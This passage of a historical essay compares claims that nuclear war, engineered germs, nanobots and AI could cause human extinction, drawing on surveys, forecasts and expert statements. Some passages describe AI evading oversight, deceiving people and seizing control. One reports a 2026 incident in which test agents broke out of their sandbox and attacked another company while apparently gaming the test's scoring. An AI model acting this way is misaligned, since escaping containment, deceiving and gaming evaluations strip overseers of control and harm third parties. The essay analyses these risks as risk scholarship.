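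Scientists find it much easier to agree that there might be more of something that already exists than that something entirely new might appear. The three other routes all required something new. Measles spreads to almost everyone and untreated rabies kills almost everyone it makes ill, but nobody had seen one disease do both. Good's argument depended on a machine that did not exist, a reason for it to harm people and some means of doing so. Drexler's depended on a replicator that could eat wild plants and outcompete bacteria.

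This explanation fits all four cases, but with only four it is easy to find one that fits. It also doesn't show whether the scientists were right. They could have been mistaken about the one remaining quantity, and in the case of fallout they probably were.

### A tradition assembled afterwards?

The seven explanations all assume that someone presented a claim about extinction to the scientific community, which did not accept it. A rival reading is that this hardly happened. On this reading, later writers who cared about extinction collected relevant-sounding sentences from old papers and arranged them into a tradition that the original writers would not have recognised.

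This view has considerable merit. Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field to the early 2000s and call the older material its "prehistory", which defines it by what came later. Von Neumann was explaining reproduction, Moore wanted to harvest magnesium and Feynman wanted to write text at a very small scale, and none of them was giving a warning. Good mentioned "extermination" only in passing, and Muehlhauser's timeline leaves out the comfortable life that Butler expected people to have under the machines.

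Some historians are open about looking for precursors. Thomas Moynihan, interviewed for Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, objects to "suspicious" history, which uses the past to discredit what people now believe. He wants to show where "clear progress has been made", and he considers the idea of human extinction a clear example. That is a legitimate aim, but a historian looking for progress towards an idea tends to notice the sentences that point to it and overlook the surrounding pages.

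The rival reading does not fit nuclear war. Szilard and Russell addressed the public on national radio, and both plainly meant that everyone might die. Their contemporaries coined the word "omnicide", the murder of everyone, which Torres finds in a 1959 *New Yorker* article by the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan. The philosopher John Somerville later popularised the word and in 1983 founded the International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide.

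Lederberg deliberately warned about microbes, and did so about as publicly as he could, addressing newspaper readers, Congress and diplomats in Geneva. But he argued that microbes could cause a catastrophic epidemic, and mentioned extinction only in a title and in one remark about an arms race.

The writers on machines, at least, knew they had predecessors. Turing and Wiener both referred to Butler, so the link between them is not a twenty-first-century invention, although it is mostly about machines taking control. Isaac Asimov brought the various dangers together well before Bostrom, in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres consider the first book-length work of non-fiction on possible existential catastrophes.

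The rival reading therefore answers part of the original question. Scientists never had to decide whether microbes or machines could cause extinction, so they did not really reject the idea. Nobody gave them a statement on it to sign, and when Michie polled computer scientists, he asked about takeover rather than extinction. Russell did send scientists a statement about hydrogen bombs, so they had to decide about those.

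### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

By 1982 the claim that nuclear war could cause human extinction was familiar enough for the journalist Jonathan Schell to build a bestselling book on it. According to *The End of the Future* in the London Review of Books, he concluded that a large-scale war "could conceivably lead to the extermination of all human life". Martin (1982), a physicist who supported the peace movement, reviewed the evidence in *Critique of nuclear extinction* and found "little or no scientific basis" for the belief.

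Martin estimated that a major global war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Famine and epidemics might kill up to several hundred million more. Fallout far from the explosions would raise rates of cancer and genetic defects by a small percentage over many decades. Even by his most extreme figures, about 4 billion people would survive, most of them in countries that were not bombed.

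He also asked why so many people believed otherwise. He suggested that activists exaggerate to stir others into action, and that people who do nothing can excuse themselves by believing the worst. One's own death may seem less threatening if nobody else is left alive. Westerners may also mistake the destruction of their own societies for the end of humanity. This last suggestion fits his estimate, which put most of the deaths in rich northern countries. But bad motives do not make a belief false, so his case depends on his estimate of the deaths. The first two explanations would also apply equally well to germs or machines.

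The numbers soon looked out of date. Martin had accepted that smoke from burning cities and forests might dim the sunlight over the northern hemisphere for a few months. In December 1983, Turco and colleagues calculated in *Nuclear winter* that darkness and temperatures below freezing could last for months, possibly after a war of only 100 megatons. The effect depends on how high the smoke rises, because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, where the air hardly mixes vertically. The soot blocks sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall changes and harvests fail in countries that took no part in the war.

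A companion paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), considered what this would do to living things and concluded that the human population might conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". The abstract in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* describes these conclusions as the consensus of a scientific meeting. About 600 people attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. In a passage reprinted in *Message of the late President Andropov to IPPNW*, the scientists compared the likely damage to the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. The Alvarez hypothesis came too late to explain the manifesto, but by 1983 it had given scientists a precedent for a global catastrophe.

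By the standard used for the manifesto, this is broad acceptance, and it came with a better explanation of how nuclear war could cause extinction. But saying that extinction "cannot be excluded" is a weak claim, and the comparison with the Cretaceous is limited because an event that kills a large share of all species might still spare one that farms, fishes and stores food. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that scholars disagree about whether people would survive even another impact on the scale of Chicxulub.

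After the new studies, Martin continued his criticism in a 1984 article, "Extinction politics". Pittock (1984), in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, objected that phrases like "doomsday beliefs" lumped together many different positions that thoughtful people sincerely held. Pittock had a point about tone, but his objection does not settle whether anyone would survive a nuclear war.

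Later modelling still points to famine, but largely not to extinction. Toon, Robock and Turco, two of whom had worked on the original nuclear winter study, describe the threat in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008) as starvation for the majority of the human population. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people, which would leave well over a billion alive. He also cites a rival group whose model puts much less soot into the upper atmosphere and produces milder results. He himself judges that nuclear war "appears unlikely to bring about extinction directly".

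The climate modeller Luke Oman is unusual in having estimated the chance that a nuclear war would leave no survivors. In an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, he put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a war that sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. He reasoned from the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, which may have cooled the climate by a similar amount about 70,000 years ago without wiping people out. The Southern Hemisphere would be the last refuge, and he gave only a 1–5% chance that conditions there would be materially worse than after Toba. If extinction could happen only under those worse conditions, his figures imply that its chance even then would be at most 1 in 100. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming without fertiliser or fuel.

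Oman had never made such an estimate before and said he might be very wrong. Two colleagues he consulted answered "very close to 0" and "very low probability". But later papers suggested that Toba had cooled the climate less than he had assumed. If so, people's survival of Toba is weak evidence that they would survive greater cooling, and his estimate loses much of its support.

Others are less confident that humanity would survive. *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, predicts winters too cold for farming for a decade or longer. It leaves open whether the few people left could live among the radioactive and toxic debris, and accepts that extinction is debatable. On the other side, the NZ Herald quotes Alan Robock, one of the leading modellers of nuclear winter, as saying that nuclear winter "could kill most of humanity",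 but that New Zealand would do better than most countries in a war confined to the north, because it could keep the meat and dairy products it normally exports.

An official review has not settled the matter. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, found that earlier studies often assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than countries now have. The largest of its four scenarios uses 2,000. The committee did no modelling and did not connect its scenarios with particular outcomes. It stressed that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of hungry people. Fallout, the original reason for thinking everyone might die, was outside its remit. In an article about the report, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided.

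Newer work has looked at particular harms. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) simulates wars that produce 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot and damage the ozone layer. It estimates that even the smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would cause thousands of deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, and that the effects would last for a century. This harm is serious but far smaller than the one predicted in *Unless Peace Comes*, in which a hole in the ozone layer would kill all exposed life beneath it.

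### What the nuclear case implies about AI

Because fears of total extinction by nuclear war "turned out to be overblown", Torres guesses that people who call artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly human abilities in every area) an existential risk are making the same mistake. But Torres adds that a thousand failed prophecies would not guarantee that the next one will fail.

Claims about extinction by machines deserve checking, because other extinction claims have tended to weaken when someone checked them. Arnold found that the cobalt dust would miss some places, and Freitas found that grey goo would have to spread slowly to avoid notice. Martin estimated that the fallout that was supposed to kill everyone would instead cause a small rise in cancer.

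Torres's other reason, that people live in Siberia, the Pacific and the Amazon, applies less well to thinking machines. Fallout thins out as it travels and soot eventually falls from the sky, whatever the survivors do. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable machine that treats human oversight as an obstacle to get around, then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. Living on a remote island would offer little protection against that.

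This reply shows only that such a machine, if it existed and behaved this way, would be more dangerous than fallout. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the danger seriously but insist that extinction needs a separate argument. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why people could not intervene, why scattered populations could not adapt and why nothing could be preserved, and evidence for one step does not establish the next. They argue that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, but that a capable machine would not necessarily seek power. The nuclear precedent cannot be used to judge whether those steps hold for machines, because no one had to consider whether a hydrogen bomb would resist being switched off.

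## Which of the three gained acceptance after the 1980s?

Lederberg, Good and Drexler each warned a different audience about a different danger. Between 1996 and 2003, four writers listed microbes, thinking machines and nanobots alongside nuclear war, and people who studied one of them began to compare it with the others. The three ideas then gained very different levels of acceptance.

### Four writers and one list

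The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. Besides nuclear and germ warfare, he discussed dangers that he thought most people overlooked, including accidents with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70%.

Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely. If you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be about the hundred-billionth person if the total is 200 billion, which makes the smaller total far more likely. Philosophers still dispute whether this reasoning is valid. The argument also doesn't depend on how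 humanity dies out, so it can't support one cause of extinction over another.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the list to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", was about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought these fields posed a danger that bombs don't, because their products might copy themselves. Like Lederberg, he worried that small groups could use them without large factories or rare materials. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. He cited Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was 30% or more, but didn't mention that it covered five centuries.

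Microbes and grey goo are frightening because they copy themselves, but self-copying explains the danger of Good's machine less well. A single ultraintelligent machine would be dangerous because it could outwit people, even if it never built another.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, discussed nanotechnology and machine intelligence alongside the familiar threat of nuclear holocaust. He also ranked, from most to least probable, the ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, an engineered microbe fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order as his own estimate and a basis for discussion.

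The British astronomer Martin Rees discussed many of the same topics in *Our Final Century* (2003), which his American publisher renamed *Our Final Hour*. He thought the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilisation would survive to 2100. His estimate is for the collapse of civilisation rather than human extinction, though both titles suggest the latter.

None of the four identified a new way that humanity could be wiped out. They relied on Drexler for nanobots and on earlier writers for the other dangers, so listing the dangers together added no evidence for any of them. But the list gave researchers a subject to work on.

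### A conference survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of the participants, who gave their best guesses at the chance of different disasters before 2100. The table shows some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
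|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes together was 19%. They considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to end humanity, and five times as likely as nuclear war. Grey goo in Drexler's original sense falls under accidents, which they considered a tenth as likely as weapons to cause extinction. Phoenix and Drexler had argued four years earlier that deliberate misuse was the greater danger, and these respondents apparently agreed.

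For natural pandemics, the participants' figure for extinction is a hundredth of their figure for a billion deaths. For nuclear war it is a tenth, and for AI the two figures are equal. The participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest, though the ratios are only a rough guide because they answered each question separately.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They don't report the number of respondents or the response rate, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to be more worried than most. The survey records what one small community believed in 2008, and nanotechnology was near the top of its list.

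### How nanotechnology dropped out

Nanotechnology stayed on some lists for a few more years. Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact*, published in 2015, included it alongside AI and synthetic biology. But in *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave separate estimates for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and none for nanotechnology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies predictions, ran a tournament that asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, and both natural and engineered germs, but not from nanobots.

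By 2025 academics gave little attention to nanobots as a possible cause of extinction. In the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the causes that academics now consider plausible and gave nanotechnology one sentence. He writes that people have raised concerns about undeveloped technologies such as "atomically precise manufacturing", and cites only Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, which had played down the danger of accidental grey goo.

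Concern about nanobots probably declined because no laboratory came close to building one that could copy itself. Researchers therefore had nothing new to study, while AI and genetic engineering kept producing results. Some of the people who had worried about nanotechnology, including Drexler, moved to AI. Nobody had proved that a self-copying nanobot was impossible, and Smalley and Drexler had not settled their argument when Smalley died in 2005.

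Nanobots now appear mainly as a tool that AI might use in scenarios of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, has suggested that a superintelligent machine might design molecular machines and use them to kill everyone, though he offers this only as an example of a method it might devise. To accept this scenario, a reader has to believe both that the machine would try to kill everyone and that Drexler was right about the chemistry.

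The idea never gained broad acceptance. At its height, some specialists took it up, and it had an institute, a few technical papers and a place in the Oxford survey. It has since lost most of that specialist support.

### Ordinary germs and mirror bacteria

Biologists have become more worried about engineered germs since the 1980s, but they still rarely claim that one could kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. He cites a study that found disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, and myxomatosis was about as bad for Australia's rabbits, but both left survivors.

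Estimates of the chance that engineered germs will cause human extinction vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers judged this extremely unlikely but did not rule it out, while Ord put the chance at 1 in 30 for the coming century, which critics consider too high. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert estimated a 1% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) estimated 0.01%.

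Few groups would want to kill everybody. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to use anthrax as a weapon in the 1990s. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it hoped to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members, so humanity would not have gone extinct even if the plan had worked.

In December 2024, a group of leading biologists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, an entirely different kind of microbe. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The group, which included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, called for a halt to research aimed at making such a cell, although some of its members had wanted to make one themselves.

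ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their reasoning. Mirror bacteria would probably resist the predators that keep other bacteria in check and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They might then spread as an invasive species and cause lethal infections on an unprecedented scale.

The argument about mirror bacteria deals with several objections that Lederberg left unanswered. The resistance that Rosebury counted on might give little protection against a mirror bacterium, and the final-size equation would not apply to one that lives in soil and water and does not need human hosts. It might also attack crops, and so threaten people who never caught it. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so these claims are inferred from what is known about ordinary bacteria. The group wrote of lethal infection in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, which leaves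 open whether anyone would survive.

The replies were mostly about timing and scope. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they did not want a ban to cover this work. The signatories had not asked for such a ban. Both sides agreed that a complete mirror cell was probably at least ten years away. Sceptics thought this was a reason to wait, but the signatories wanted to act before anyone's career or company depended on making mirror cells.

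Policy on mirror life has followed the pattern of the 1970s, but faster. Scientists discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference there, and met again in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a precautionary moratorium. As with the 1972 treaty, people can support a moratorium without deciding whether everyone would die.

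Specialists have therefore taken up the idea of mirror bacteria, and they explain how a microbe might reach everyone better than any earlier author did. A small community of specialists also works on the broader claim about engineered germs, but most of them expect such a catastrophe to leave survivors.

### The statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help.

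The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of the main AI companies. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. No comparable group had made such a statement about microbes or nanobots.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto named a process, fallout, but the 2023 statement gives none, so hundreds of people could sign it while disagreeing about how AI would cause extinction. Some signatories ran companies that sold AI, and critics suspected them of advertising its power or distracting regulators from present harms. That suspicion is harder to apply to Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely.

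Plenty of experts disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fear was ridiculous, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely. A list of signatures doesn't measure how many experts hold each view.

### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The table gives each survey's main question about extinction.

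| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | What they gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | An "extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this wording | 15% | The same | 5% |
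| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | 10% |

The first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also asked about Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Only 29% of respondents thought the argument was at least 61% likely to be broadly correct, and half put the chance at 40% or lower. Their median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome therefore does not simply reflect agreement with Good.

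His argument remains unsettled. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some AI systems can now propose and test improvements to themselves, including ones that make them better at finding further improvements, but points out that these results alone do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. In the toy equation for the intelligence explosion, they suggest that p is above 0 but not that it has reached 1.

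*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the exact wording of the 2023 question and gives a mean answer of 16.2%, over three times the median. A minority of very worried respondents raises the mean. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also tried other wordings in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

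AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the organisers invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, some of which they removed because the invitation had gone to the wrong person. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

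The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion may have changed much less than that, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. A median of 5% in 2023 means that no more than half of the respondents said 10% or higher. In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51% did. If the 2023 share was already close to half, a shift of a few per cent of respondents could have doubled the median. The mean does not jump in this way, and it rose by only about two percentage points.

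The low response rate is a more serious problem, because worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection effects among the known weaknesses of such surveys, but suggests that optimists about the field's potential may be overrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions in 2024, about 760 gave at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, hundreds of published researchers still gave that answer, compared with a few dozen at most in Michie's poll of 1972.

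The choice of respondents can strongly affect the result, as is clear from a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI and existential risk. They answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors put the risk at between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

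For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. The models' answer matches the latest human median, but they were trained on human writing, including a great deal about these surveys.

The wording used since 2022 also covers human disempowerment, so a respondent could give a high answer without expecting anyone to die, as in Michie's poll. Newspapers mostly left this part out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

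Most AI researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread. About 70% had that level of concern about dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% had it about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, which was Wiener's worry. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry mostly about something more likely.

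### Forecasters who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 to find out why informed people disagree so much about extinction. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters volunteered, so there is no response rate. They spent months making predictions, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other, with prizes for good forecasts and good arguments. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

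| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered germs | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts and the superforecasters both ranked AI first and put nuclear war well below it. But the experts' figure for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The experts may know things that the superforecasters don't, or people who think extinction is likely may be more inclined to become experts on it.

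Later events gave a little evidence that the experts were better than the superforecasters at predicting AI progress. Participants had also forecast when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave an 8.6% chance of this by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. But a better forecast about mathematics doesn't guarantee a better one about extinction, and the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the long-term risk.

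The superforecasters' doubts seem to be about the size of the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. This time the superforecasters gave the higher estimate, 70% against the experts' 62%.

Many alarming figures concern this more limited kind of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing much changed. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people, about one person in 8,000, or if it killed nobody and cost $100 billion.

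### RAND's search for a mechanism

RAND is an American research organisation that has long advised the government on nuclear strategy. In 2025 three of its researchers examined three ways AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered disease, and deliberate damage to the climate with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide.

The researchers did not think nuclear war would kill everyone, even if a machine fired every warhead. They took disease more seriously, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and a machine would have to find and kill them too. Heating the planet had this problem least, because if the temperature rose far enough, nowhere on Earth would be safe. But it would need industry on an enormous scale, which people would have some chance of noticing. The researchers could neither show that AI would definitely be able to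 cause extinction by any of these methods nor rule it out.

They also wrote that to cause human extinction, a machine would have to aim at it, control important physical systems, deceive or persuade people into helping, and keep itself running after people were gone. This is the most complete answer to Butler's point that machines depend on people. The first requirement is questionable, though, because a machine that was indifferent to people, like the one ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, could kill them without aiming to.

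Two of RAND's three methods are older routes to extinction with a machine in charge, and much of the current discussion also concerns such routes. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe. It might make wars worse, advance dangerous biology faster than governments can respond, or escape human control. In the first two, bombs and microbes would kill people, so Arnold's and Rosebury's reasons for expecting survivors still apply unless the AI can overcome them.

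### The warnings of 2026

Public warnings became much blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times reports in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI follow human values, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within the next ten years at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also said the current risk was low and that his figure assumed a lack of proper safeguards.

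The researcher Paul Christiano also joined in, but he warned of takeover rather than extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The organisers admit that the sample is unrepresentative, since they found interviewees through their own contacts and many interviewees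 worked on safety.

These are the opinions of individuals, and their employers do not necessarily share them. They are still evidence of acceptance, because IBM's experts told newspapers in 1960 that electronic brains were no threat, while some of the people building the machines in 2026 said they were a threat.

An incident in July had contributed to this. During a security test, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that two outside groups counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. Nobody had told them to attack another company. This is close to Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" and to what Wiener had feared. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes the two months that followed as a possible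 turning point, after a long period in which the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument.

The incident may have changed public opinion as Castle Bravo did in 1954. But nobody died, and the agents showed no ability to kill people. It also came three years after the 2023 statement, so it cannot explain why specialists had begun to take the idea seriously.

Many members of the public now also think AI could destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults from mid-September. Some 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. The survey is evidence of how widely the idea has spread, but it provides little evidence of whether specialists accept it.

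Governments have been more guarded. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the one-sentence statement in a speech, as a quotation from experts. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI but not to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments supported, opens with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any of them. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence in September 2026, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

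Extinction by AI is therefore the only one of the three ideas to have gained broad acceptance, as shown by a joint statement and repeated surveys of AI researchers, though no official assessment endorses it. These researchers have accepted a less definite claim than physicists did in 1955. Many agree that their machines might cause extinction or something comparable, but they have not agreed on how the machines would kill people, and the surveys do not show how many of them expect any deaths.
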